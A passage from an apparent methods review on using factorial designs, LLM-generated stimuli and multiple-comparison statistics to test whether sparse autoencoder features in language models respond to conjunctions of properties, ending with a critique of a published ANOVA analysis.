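|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Exact, but a flaw recurs in every item | Low | Often stilted |
| Natural text | Little | High | High |
| Generator model | Good if the request is strict and someone checks the result | High, apart from repeated habits | Usually high |

A template fills fixed slots from word lists, so it can repeat the same mistake in thousands of items, and generating more of them won't average the mistake out. *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* examined the 8,064 two-gap items, which came from a small grammar. In 2,304 of them, a phrase like "John's talking to" could also mean "John is talking to". GPT-2 preferred the grammatical continuation in 5.6% of all the items, 7.0% of those without this ambiguity, and six of ten new items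 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The interaction had the right sign in 69% of all the original items, 73% of the unambiguous ones, and eight of the ten new ones. Ten items are too few for a precise comparison, and the new ones also had simpler subjects ("the story about" instead of "Bob's decision to dance with").

Rare combinations are hard to find in natural text. If 5 messages in 10,000 are from children asking about medication, finding 400 of them takes about 800,000 messages. Cao, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints*, searched about 129 million Reddit comments for simple sentences such as "The body hit the floor". Sentences in exactly this form were so rare that the researchers used a program to trim longer ones, and after manual review they had 367. They also had experts write sentences and sampled others from Llama 2, now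 an old model. All three methods reliably produced natural and typical sentences, but the experts' were the best. The model's sentences sometimes had the wrong meaning. When the prompt asked for "hit" in the sense of "reach, encounter", one sample was "We hit the road at dawn", but three others described physical blows.

Some researchers use models only for first drafts. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) needed sets of six sentences with the same subject and verb but different material between them, such as "The violinist … leaves the stage". They drafted the sentences with LLaMA-3.2 and the AI search service Perplexity, then corrected them extensively. They accepted a set only if all six versions were plausible, natural and equivalent in meaning. This gave them 60 sentences per condition for a reading experiment with 475 people.

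### Generated text in tests of features

Interpretability researchers already use generated text to check what a feature responds to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They left a description of the feature out of the prompt because, in early trials, including one had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those activated on at most a fifth.

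Bad writing doesn't seem to explain these failures. Tian and colleagues showed people 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their features, without saying where the passages came from. The raters judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of the genuine examples. A low sensitivity therefore means the feature misses texts its label covers. But texts that resemble the strongest examples belong to the "both" cell, so the additive and conjunctive medication features could each have a sensitivity of 100%.

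The same applies to text that a model writes from a label. Tigges and colleagues used this method to produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the labels describe something the neurons respond to, but not that any neuron computes an AND.

Agents, which are language models that choose and run their own tests, also write texts that should leave the feature inactive. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called DAFI. It writes "positive" prompts that fit a description of the feature and "boundary" prompts that are close in meaning but fall outside it. DAFI runs both kinds through the model and can revise the description for up to ten rounds. Its input score combines the share of positive prompts that activate the feature with the share of boundary prompts that don't. On 100 features,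 DAFI scored 91.4% and an earlier agent, SAGE, scored 78.3%.

An adult's question about ibuprofen would be a natural boundary prompt for "child asking about medication", so this comes close to a factorial test. But the score only records whether each activation is above a threshold, so it would not show that a feature is additive. At a threshold of 3, the additive feature passes as "medication and a child". At a threshold of 1.5, it fails under that description but passes if the agent changes the description to "medication or a child".

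Small test sets allow the same error. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes 24 test cases by default, including negative and adversarial ones, and aims for 80% accuracy. Twenty correct predictions meet that target, so the description could be wrong about four adults who ask about medication and still pass.

### Fluent sentences that make weak stimuli

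Alzahrani (2025), in *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli*, found that people rated 16 sentences by ChatGPT as more acceptable than 16 by researchers. People should read the second half of a phrase like "a kind teacher and a diligent student" faster because it has the same structure as the first. But when 31 second-language speakers read ChatGPT's sentences, the difference in reading speed was small and far from significant (p = 0.68). The sentences may not be the cause of this weak result, because the experiment was small and lacked one of the original study's conditions.

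Other comparisons suggest that generated text separates experimental conditions less clearly than text written by people. *Generating Neurolinguistic Stimuli using LLM Prompting* (Qian, Patten and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 short scenarios from GPT-4o with 30 by clinical experts. Three raters who didn't know the source found the model's scenarios about as natural and more uniform, but the experts' scenarios distinguished expected from unexpected endings more clearly. In *Generating Experimental Text Stimuli for Psychological Research Using ChatGPT*, 60 students read dating profiles and rated how close they would feel to the person. The revealing profile scored 1.94 points higher than the reserved one when a researcher wrote them, and 1.37 points higher when GPT-4 did. Each source supplied only one profile of each kind, so the smaller difference for GPT-4 might be particular to these four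 texts.

A weak manipulation is especially harmful to a test of interaction. In the thresholded sum where medication and a child each contribute 2 and the bias is −2.5, the output in the "both" cell is 1.5. If the generator expresses both properties at 70% of the intended strength, that output falls to 0.3 (1.4 + 1.4 − 2.5), and the researcher could easily miss the conjunction.

### How a generator can spoil the cells

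A model asked to leave out a property often mentions it to exclude it. When asked for a question about aspirin with no child involved, it may write "My kids are grown up now, but how does aspirin work?" *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that rewrite a text to change its category. They often make a minimal edit, such as adding "not", which frequently fails to change the category. Sometimes they copy the original.

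A model writing sentences for the "both" cell may make them too dramatic. The prompt in *SAEExplainer* asks for sentences that activate the feature "HIGHLY" and match its description unambiguously. That suits its purpose, but in a factorial experiment such a request could turn a child's question about tablets into an emergency, which would add the danger that the controls are supposed to keep out. Even a harmless instruction can add drama. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025), asking Llama 3 8B to make texts more "humorous" also made them more "melodramatic" than the control text in every comparison.

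Model-generated text is also repetitive. Tian and colleagues found that 27.9% of pairs of generated passages for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18.0% of pairs of original examples. If every child in the generated sentences is called Lily, a feature that responds to "Lily" will seem to respond to children. The prompt for the ten Gemini items includes a list of permitted names and a request to avoid "Kim".

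Style can also differ between cells. The model writing the sentences may add spelling mistakes and exclamation marks to children's messages. If it adds them equally for both topics, their effect cancels in the interaction contrast, but it may add more when a frightened child asks about tablets than when a child asks about magnets. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes the vocabulary, syntax and token statistics along with the intended property.

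Finally, the generator and the tested model may share training data or assumptions. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) measured how much an assigned persona changed models' answers to unrelated questions. GPT-5.5 wrote 94 of the questions and was one of the eight models tested. Its answers to its own questions shifted least, so the overlap didn't seem to inflate the effect. The paper's greater concern is that all language models may share assumptions about what a normal answer is, which changing the generator would not fix. A set of perhaps 50 human-written items is a useful check for these shared assumptions.

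### Requesting and checking the items

The researcher should request all four versions of an item at once, as the prompt for the Gemini items does, because separate requests may produce four different scenes. It is safer still to request one frame, two ways to introduce the asker and two topics, then combine them with a short program, so that no word appears only in the "both" version. The claim being tested determines what should vary from item to item. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a feature for a grammatical contrast should survive changes of vocabulary, while a feature for a particular word need not. A medication feature should therefore respond to insulin as well as aspirin.

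Some combinations will read oddly, so the generator should have the option of not writing them. In the editing procedure of *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editor must leave everything outside the edit unchanged, including awkward phrasing, and may declare an edit infeasible. A second model judges each rewrite, a third corrects the failures once, and the researchers discard those that fail again. In a factorial experiment, all four versions of an item should be discarded if one fails, because otherwise the cells would contain different items.

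In psychology, a "manipulation check" tests whether stimuli vary the property they are supposed to vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) considers such checks crucial for generated stimuli. Here, judge models from a different family than the generator read one message at a time, without knowing its cell or the hypothesis. They give separate ratings from 0 to 10 for how clearly the message is about medication and how clearly the writer is a child. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a similar separation for feature descriptions, with a Qwen model and a Mistral model each testing descriptions the other had written.

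The ratings then get their own two-by-two analysis. In this invented example, the generator has made both properties more obvious when they occur together:

| Mean rating | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About medication | 0.2 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Writer is a child | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose an additive feature gains 0.3 for each point of the first rating and 0.25 for each point of the second. On these messages its interaction contrast would be 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.74, even though the feature doesn't compute a conjunction. The medication rating should therefore be equally high with and without a child, and the child rating equally high with and without medication, within a margin fixed in advance.

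The judges can also create such a pattern, for example if they consider any mention of a drug more striking when a child is present. The researcher can test for this by hiding the introduction and having the judges rate the question alone. If the contrast disappears and the questions are word for word the same in both cells, the judges created it. People should also rate a random sample from every cell. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) points out that when the researcher wants human ratings, human responses are valid by definition, but a model's aren't necessarily. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if people find no errors in 60 messages, the true error rate could still be about 5%.

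Judges only check for the leaks they are asked about, so the researcher should also use a simple text classifier to find others. The researcher trains it on some of the items to recognise the "both" cell from word counts, then treats its score on the remaining items like a feature's activation. Because the score is a weighted sum of the counts, its interaction contrast is zero on average if each word's average frequency is additive across the four cells. If "mum" appears in a third of the "both" messages and nowhere else, the contrast will be positive, and the classifier's largest weights will identify the word. Word counts ignore order, so the researcher should repeat the test with pairs of words.

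### The generator as a third factor

The last precaution is to have at least two generators from different families write equal numbers of items, and to compare the results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models recognise that a conversation is a test, found that including a Claude model's first reply raised the estimated probability of a test by 0.09 compared with the user's message alone, while including a GPT model's reply raised it by 0.31. The generator's identity accounted for only 2.8% of the variance in these estimates, so the choice of generator can matter even when it explains little of the variance.

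Suppose the medication feature has an interaction contrast of 1.4 on one generator's messages and 0.1 on the other's. With 200 messages per cell from each, the average of 0.75 would be highly significant, but it would describe neither set. The researcher should report the contrast for each generator and look for the cause if the contrasts differ. Two or three generators are too few to represent all possible writers, so agreement between them counts only as a successful replication.

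### Filtering by the feature's own response

When a message about a child and medication fails to activate the feature, it is tempting to treat it as a bad example and replace it. This can turn a sum into a conjunction. Suppose that the additive feature's activations vary normally within each cell, with a standard deviation of 2. The stronger half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.6:

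| Messages kept | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Only the stronger half of "both" | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Also only the weaker half of the single-property cells | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

The last row looks more conjunctive than the real conjunctive feature, whose contrast is 3.6. An agent would make the same selection, without anyone intending it, if it kept rewriting its positive prompts until they activated the feature and its boundary prompts until they didn't. In the blind ratings by Tian and colleagues, people found most of the failed passages indistinguishable from real examples, which is a good reason to doubt the claim that the removed messages were bad.

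Removing whole items doesn't help if the researcher decides which to remove by their interaction contrast. The researcher should select items using only the text and its ratings, and fix the list before running the tested model. Activation feedback is still useful for exploring what a feature might respond to, if the final experiment uses items that played no part in the exploration.

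## How should the data be analysed when thousands of features are tested?

Running a fixed list of items through the model once gives the activations of every feature in a dictionary, so testing all of them takes almost no extra computation. This makes it easy to overestimate how much independent evidence the items contain, and to pick out features that look conjunctive only by chance.

### What counts as error when a network is deterministic

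Statistical tests compare an effect with error, the variation that remains when the conditions stay the same. People respond to the same word at different speeds on different trials, but a network gives the same activations every time. As Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out, the only randomness comes from the inputs and interventions that the researcher samples. Running one message a thousand times therefore adds no evidence. A claim about "children asking about medication" covers countless messages that nobody has tested, so the items are the sample, and the error is the variation from item to item. (A claim about language models in general would need a sample of models too.)

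In 1973 Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in psycholinguistics. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) explain it in *Can We Count on LLMs?* with an example that Clark took from Edmund Coleman. Suppose that people are equally good at a task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks a few of each at random, tests many people and finds that they do significantly better with nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results may hold up with new participants, because they are true of the chosen words, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general. The experimenters treated words as a fixed effect, which assumes that other words would give the same result. Treating words as a random effect means including the differences between them in the error.

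Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that ignoring the differences between stimuli could, in extreme cases, make false positives at least ten times as common as intended. Brain-imaging researchers made the same mistake decades later. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, judged that 63 of 100 experiments should have treated their stimuli as a sample, and they knew of no primary study that had treated both its stimuli and its participants this way. In most of the datasets they reanalysed, the mistake had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%. The inflation grew with more participants and shrank with more stimuli.

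Language models can be just as sensitive to the choice of items. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often a word occurred in a list of 20. It was right 48.2% of the time when the words were "mango" and "peach", and 29.6% of the time when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". Rewording the question raised its accuracy on the mango and peach lists to 76.2%. With 500 lists per condition, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points, but that covers only new lists with the same words and the same question.

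### One contrast per item

If each item has all four versions, the simplest valid analysis is to compute one interaction contrast per item and test whether the mean of these values differs from zero. These six invented items have the same cell means as the conjunctive medication feature:

| Item | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
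| Insulin | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Eye drops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cough syrup | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Ibuprofen | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The contrasts have a standard deviation of 1.88, so their mean has a standard error of 1.88/√6 = 0.77. A t test divides the mean, 3.6, by 0.77 to get t = 4.7, which gives p = 0.005. This p-value is valid only if the contrasts are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with six items.

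A sign-flip permutation test needs only the weaker assumption that, if the effects are additive, an item's contrast is as likely to be some amount above zero as the same amount below it. The researcher reverses the signs of the contrasts in every possible combination and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the real one. Six items have 64 combinations. The contrast for the eye drops is zero, so flipping its sign doesn't change the mean. Four combinations therefore count (the other five signs all kept or all reversed, each with the eye drops flipped or not), which gives p = 4/64 = 0.06. Even a very large effect on the other five items couldn't give a smaller value. With hundreds of items there are too many combinations to try, so the researcher uses a random sample of them.

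A mixed model, which is a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once, is useful when items share something that also varies, such as a drug. Suppose the contrast varies between drugs with a standard deviation of 1, and between items about the same drug with a standard deviation of 2. With 500 items about five drugs, the standard error is 0.46, but an analysis that ignores the drugs would give 0.10. Spreading the same 500 items over 50 drugs reduces the true standard error to 0.17.

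### Tokens and paraphrases are not extra items

A mixed model estimates the error correctly only if it includes a random slope, which lets the relevant effect differ between units. For interactions, Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, recommends a slope for the highest-order combination of factors that vary within a unit. In the medication experiment, the model should let the interaction vary across the pairs of drugs and matched control topics. With one reading per item in each cell, an item-level slope is unnecessary because the error already includes the variation it would capture.

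Barr simulated experiments with 24 units and no interaction, in which one factor varied between units and the other within them. A model without the slope falsely detected an interaction in 17% of runs when each unit had four observations per cell, 27% with eight and 40% with sixteen. With the slope, the rate stayed at about 6%. Without it, extra observations of the same units strengthened the apparent evidence for an interaction, even though the number of units stayed the same.

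Counting every token of a message, or every near-duplicate message, as a separate observation has the same effect. For example, suppose a generator model writes 50 scenarios and ten paraphrases of each, and the contrasts of two paraphrases of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The 500 items then carry as much information as 500/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 91 independent ones. A test that treats all 500 as independent would have a false positive rate of about 40% instead of 5%. Averaging over the paraphrases of each scenario and testing the 50 averages avoids this.

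### Testing for a difference between differences

Researchers often skip the interaction test. Suppose medication raises a feature's activation by 1.2 when a child asks (p = 0.008) and by 0.8 when an adult asks (p = 0.08), each with a standard error of 0.45. The difference between the two effects is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.64 and a p-value of 0.53 if the estimates are independent. It would therefore be a mistake to report that the feature responds to medication only when a child asks, even though only that effect is significant at the 0.05 level.

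Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, looked for this mistake in 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, researchers compared two effects in a way that required an interaction test. They used the correct procedure in 78 articles, and in the other 79 they made the error at least once, reporting that one effect was significant and the other was not. In another 120 articles on cellular and molecular neuroscience, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found at least 25 with the error and none with the correct test. They thought the missing interaction would have been significant in about a third of the error cases in the main sample, but readers couldn't tell whether it would have been in the rest.

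### How many items are enough?

Suppose each cell has n separate messages and activations within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. A main effect is the difference between two averages of two cells each, so its standard error is σ/√n. The interaction contrast adds and subtracts the four cell means without averaging them, so its standard error is 2σ/√n. An interaction half as large as a main effect is therefore a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as many messages.

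A feature with means of 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.0 has main effects of 2.0 and an interaction contrast of 1.0. If σ is 2, an 80% chance of detecting a main effect requires about 8 messages per cell, while the same chance of detecting the interaction requires about 125. An ideal AND needs no more messages for the interaction than for a main effect, because its interaction contrast and the standard error of that contrast are both twice as large as those for a main effect. Small samples are therefore most likely to miss partial interactions, such as a sum with a modest boost when both properties are present.

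Writing each item in all four versions reduces the number of items needed, because whatever the versions share cancels in the contrast. If the activations of an item's versions correlate at r, the variance of its contrast is 4σ²(1 − r). With r = 0.75, about 31 items with four versions each can replace the 125 messages per cell. If the versions have little in common, r is close to zero and there is almost no saving.

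### Activations that are mostly zero

Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most text, so many items will have a contrast of exactly zero. These items pull the mean toward zero but don't affect a sign-flip test, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. If only k items have a non-zero contrast, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ, so at least six such items are needed to get below 0.05. Taking logarithms is a poor remedy. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researcher must first add a constant, and the result depends on which constant they choose.

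Very rare features are usually not worth testing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) first ranked features by selectivity, but the top tokens of the twelve highest-ranked features occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for an intervention. Ranking by raw firing frequency selected features that were always on, so the paper restricted the firing rate to a range. For a factorial test, a good way to filter features is by the number of items with a non-zero contrast. Reversing the signs of the contrasts doesn't change this number, so the filter can't favour positive interactions, whereas a filter based on the "both" cell alone could.

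A cell mean of 0.2 is also ambiguous, because the feature may respond at 0.2 to every message or at 4.0 to one message in twenty, and only the second pattern would set off an alarm. Researchers should report the firing rate and the mean activation when the feature fires, along with the cell mean.

### Showing that one property alone does little

A conjunctive pattern also requires each property alone to leave the activation close to baseline, and failing to find a difference isn't evidence of this. An equivalence test can provide that evidence because its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as some margin, such as 0.5. The researcher tests separately whether the difference is below +0.5 and above −0.5, each at the 5% level. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5.

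This part of the experiment often determines how many items are needed. Suppose that medication alone raises the activation by 0.2, that σ is 2 and that r is 0.75. The experiment then needs about 140 items to have an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below 0.5, although a handful would be enough to detect an interaction contrast of 3.6. The number needed may be smaller, because activations probably vary less in cells where the feature is mostly inactive.

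The conditions for a conjunctive pattern don't need a correction for multiple testing within a single feature, because all of them must hold. The p-value for the whole pattern is the largest of the individual p-values. A correction is needed when a researcher tests many features and reports the ones that pass.

### Thousands of features, millions of pairs

Testing 16,384 features at the 5% level would produce about 819 false positives if none had an interaction. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 possible pairs, and testing every feature on every pair means about 81 million tests and 4 million false positives. Even if 100 of the 16,384 features do have an interaction and the experiment detects 80 of them, about 91% of the significant results will be false positives.

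The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, however the tests are related. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a different aim, which is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported features. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the first k features. With six invented features the limits are:

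| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.0095 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Features accepted | 5 (uncorrected) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

For 16,384 features, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.000003, which means an effect of about 4.7 standard errors instead of 2.0. Testing every feature on all 4,950 pairs makes 81 million tests and raises the threshold to about 6.2 standard errors. To keep the same chance of detecting an interaction as in a single test, an experiment needs roughly four times as many items at the first threshold and six times as many at the second. Writing the messages is a bigger obstacle to testing all pairs than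 the correction, since 100 items per pair, at four messages per item, would require almost two million messages.

A sign-flip test can also correct for multiple testing. The researcher reverses the signs of the contrasts for a random set of items, using the same set for every feature, then computes a t statistic for each feature and records only the largest absolute value. This is repeated perhaps 10,000 times, and the threshold for all features is the value that the largest statistic exceeds in 5% of repetitions. This maximum-statistic test accounts for overlap between features. For example, Bonferroni counts twenty near-copies of a medication feature as twenty tests, but the copies hardly raise the maximum. Using t statistics instead of raw contrasts keeps a few very active features from setting the threshold.

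Holm's method suits a short list of candidates. The maximum-statistic test is better for a claim about one feature found by searching a whole dictionary. Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense in a first screen, where a second experiment will catch the mistakes. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) describes such a screen of 16,384 features. The screen counts the protein sequences in which a feature fires, rather than positions within them. It requires a false discovery rate of at most 0.001, a minimum effect size, and firing in at least 5% of the sequences of interest.

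The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, and features of one network are often correlated. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, synthetic variables that imitate the correlations among the features but carry no extra information about the outcome. A feature is selected only if it is more strongly associated with the outcome than its knockoff is, by a large enough margin. The number of knockoffs that exceed their features by the same margin gives an estimate of how many features were selected by chance.

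Estimating how many features interact doesn't require deciding which ones do. If 1,400 of the 16,384 features are significant at the 5% level, at least about 600 probably have an interaction, because at most about 820 would be expected to reach significance by chance. Johnston and colleagues likewise used a model comparison to estimate the share of nonlinear neurons without testing each one for significance.

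### Two dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found active voxels in the salmon. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and the activity disappeared when they applied it. *Go Figure* (2025) reports that many readers misunderstood the study because its only figure showed the uncorrected result, and recommends showing both the corrected and uncorrected results.

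*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a copy of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing about sentiment. The authors ran 300 film-review sentences through it and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, though the authors don't expect these to survive a correction. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy, and a correction wouldn't remove that result. A random network still passes on information about which words occur, so the probe found something real that the network had not learned. Incidental interactions are a similar problem in factorial tests, and only a comparison with random networks and unrelated factors can deal with them.

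### Choosing a feature and testing it on the same data

Estimates of interactions can be misleading even when the tests are corrected for multiple comparisons. Suppose that all 16,384 features are additive and that each interaction contrast has a standard error of 0.5. The largest contrast will be around 2.0, because the maximum of that many random values is typically about four standard errors above zero. A researcher who selects that feature and reports its interaction as 2.0 is doing a circular analysis. The feature's expected contrast on new items is zero. The largest estimates of real interactions also tend to shrink on new items, because they tend to have been inflated by noise.

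The remedy is to select candidate features with one set of items and test them with another. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), features that rank highly on a development set are "candidates". They become "validated" after passing tests on independent data, and "causal" after an intervention. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses 60% of its 1,200 text sequences to train the autoencoder, 20% to select features and 20% to evaluate them.

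For the medication feature, each scenario and each drug should appear in only one of the discovery and confirmation sets, because a paraphrase of a discovery item adds little new evidence. The passages that suggested the label should also go in the discovery set. Splitting leaves fewer items for each stage, but the second stage has far fewer tests. With 20 candidates, Holm's strictest p-value threshold is 0.0025 instead of 0.000003. At 0.0025, the equivalence test that took about 140 items takes about 300.

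Confirmation shows that a feature's response is reproducible, but not that the feature affects the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores based on how activations vary with behaviour generally can't determine the effect of changing a feature. Natural text may never move the activations in the direction of the change, so the model's response in that direction stays unknown. They also switched off single features in four models and compared the effects with predictions. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in activation, had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from linear probes. The probes did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and a probe that reads only the last token predicts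 no change for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens. They selected features with 7,063 prompts and measured these effects with another 1,755.

### Looking at the results early

Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant also produces false positives. If a researcher checks after every 50 items, up to 500, and stops when p < 0.05, the false positive rate is about 19%. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that contain the true value at every sample size simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The researcher can then check as often as necessary and stop at any time. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version is still ±0.07 after 2,000 tests, more than twice as wide as a comparable interval for a fixed sample. A version that adapts to the variance reduced this to about ±0.005 when Asiaee measured how well parts of GPT-2 restored its behaviour.

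That version is based on betting. Under additivity, an item's non-zero contrast should be positive half the time. Someone who starts with 1 unit of money and always bets half of their current total on "positive" multiplies that total by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss, so the expected amount never grows. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. Eight positive contrasts in a row bring the total to 25.6 units, which is enough to reject additivity at the 5% level.

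*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applied such bets to the effects of switching features off. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Khera limited the false discovery rate among 89 candidate features with a variant of Benjamini-Hochberg that uses the winnings and remains valid under any dependence between features. Six features passed, and five of them had published interpretations that fit the task. The knockoff method selected no features from the same data, perhaps because this version assumed normally distributed values, and the values of mostly inactive features aren't normally distributed.

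### A short preregistration

Preregistration means writing down the analysis, with a date, before running the tested model on the confirmation items. Exploration doesn't need it, but researchers should label exploratory results, as Guo and colleagues do with their "post hoc" analyses. The plan should name exact contrasts, particularly when a factor has more than two levels. With three age groups, for example, an overall F test wouldn't show which ages differ, so Schad and colleagues advise testing planned contrasts instead. A plan for confirming 20 candidate features for medication and children could be:

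| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The feature has a conjunctive pattern for "about medication" and "the asker is a child" |
| Population | English questions to a public assistant about any common medicine |
| Items | 300 scenarios in four versions each, with 50 drugs and two generator models, none used in the discovery stage |
| Response | Activation at the last token of the topic word, with the encoder's weighted sum as a second scale |
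| Exclusions | Whole items only, based on the text and blind ratings, before running the tested model |
| Unit of analysis | One interaction contrast per item, with a random slope for each drug and its control topic |
| Interaction | Mean contrast above 0.3, the largest value found for unrelated pairs of factors |
| Other conditions | "Both" mean above each single-property mean, and each of those within 0.5 of baseline in an equivalence test |
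| Correction | Largest p-value among the conditions for each feature, then Holm's method across the 20 features |
| Stopping | After all 300 items, with no earlier look at the contrasts |
| Inconclusive result | The confidence interval for a single-property effect includes values both inside and outside the margin |

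## What have factorial designs found inside language models?

Published experiments on language models usually follow only parts of such a plan. Some researchers use factorial designs to look for an interaction, while others cross two factors so that the interaction averages out and they can measure each main effect on its own.

### A feature for formality and emotion

Claflin looked for computation that a sum of sparse autoencoder features leaves out. Claflin first trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network, called a neural factorization machine, to predict the autoencoder's errors from its features. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features plus a weighted sum of their pairwise products. The products matter because multiplying two features that are each 0 or 1 gives their AND. The second network removed 23.4%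 of the error, but the products accounted for only 4.5% of that reduction.

Claflin trained another sparse autoencoder, with 7,500 features, on this network's 300-number internal vectors to find out what the network had learned. Google's Gemini model wrote test texts that were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. Feature 4022 had the highest ANOVA score of the 7,500, with F = 26.72 and p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹.

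This F almost certainly doesn't test the interaction. An interaction test in a two-by-two design has one degree of freedom, because a single contrast describes the whole interaction. With one degree of freedom, an F of 26.72 has a p-value of at least 2 × 10⁻⁷, however many texts there are, and the reported p-value is about 80 times smaller. The reported value fits a test of whether the four cell means differ in any way, with three degrees of freedom and 40 observations. The figures for feature 1113, Claflin's counterexample, fit the same explanation. Its F of 0.022 was reported with p = 0.996, but an interaction test with that F would have p = 0.88.

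An additive feature can pass such a test. With ten messages per cell and a standard deviation of 1, the additive medication feature would typically have an F of about 27. Picking the best of 7,500 features is a smaller problem, because a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value only to 0.00002. Feature 4022 therefore responds differently to the four kinds of text, but that could be due to formality alone, emotion alone or their sum. Claflin reports weaker interaction effects for feature 2020, even though it was the most active on formal, emotional texts and so looks like the more natural candidate for an AND.

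Claflin then clamped feature 4022 (fixed its activation at chosen values) and measured how the logits changed for four groups of words, also supplied by Gemini. The formal, unemotional group included "therefore", for example, and the casual, emotional group included "totally". This time Claflin tested for an interaction between the words' formality and emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027).

However, the factors here describe the output words instead of the input text. Suppose a feature promotes "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" and has no effect on the other three groups. The changes in the four groups would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, a perfect conjunctive pattern, even if a single property of the input had activated the feature.

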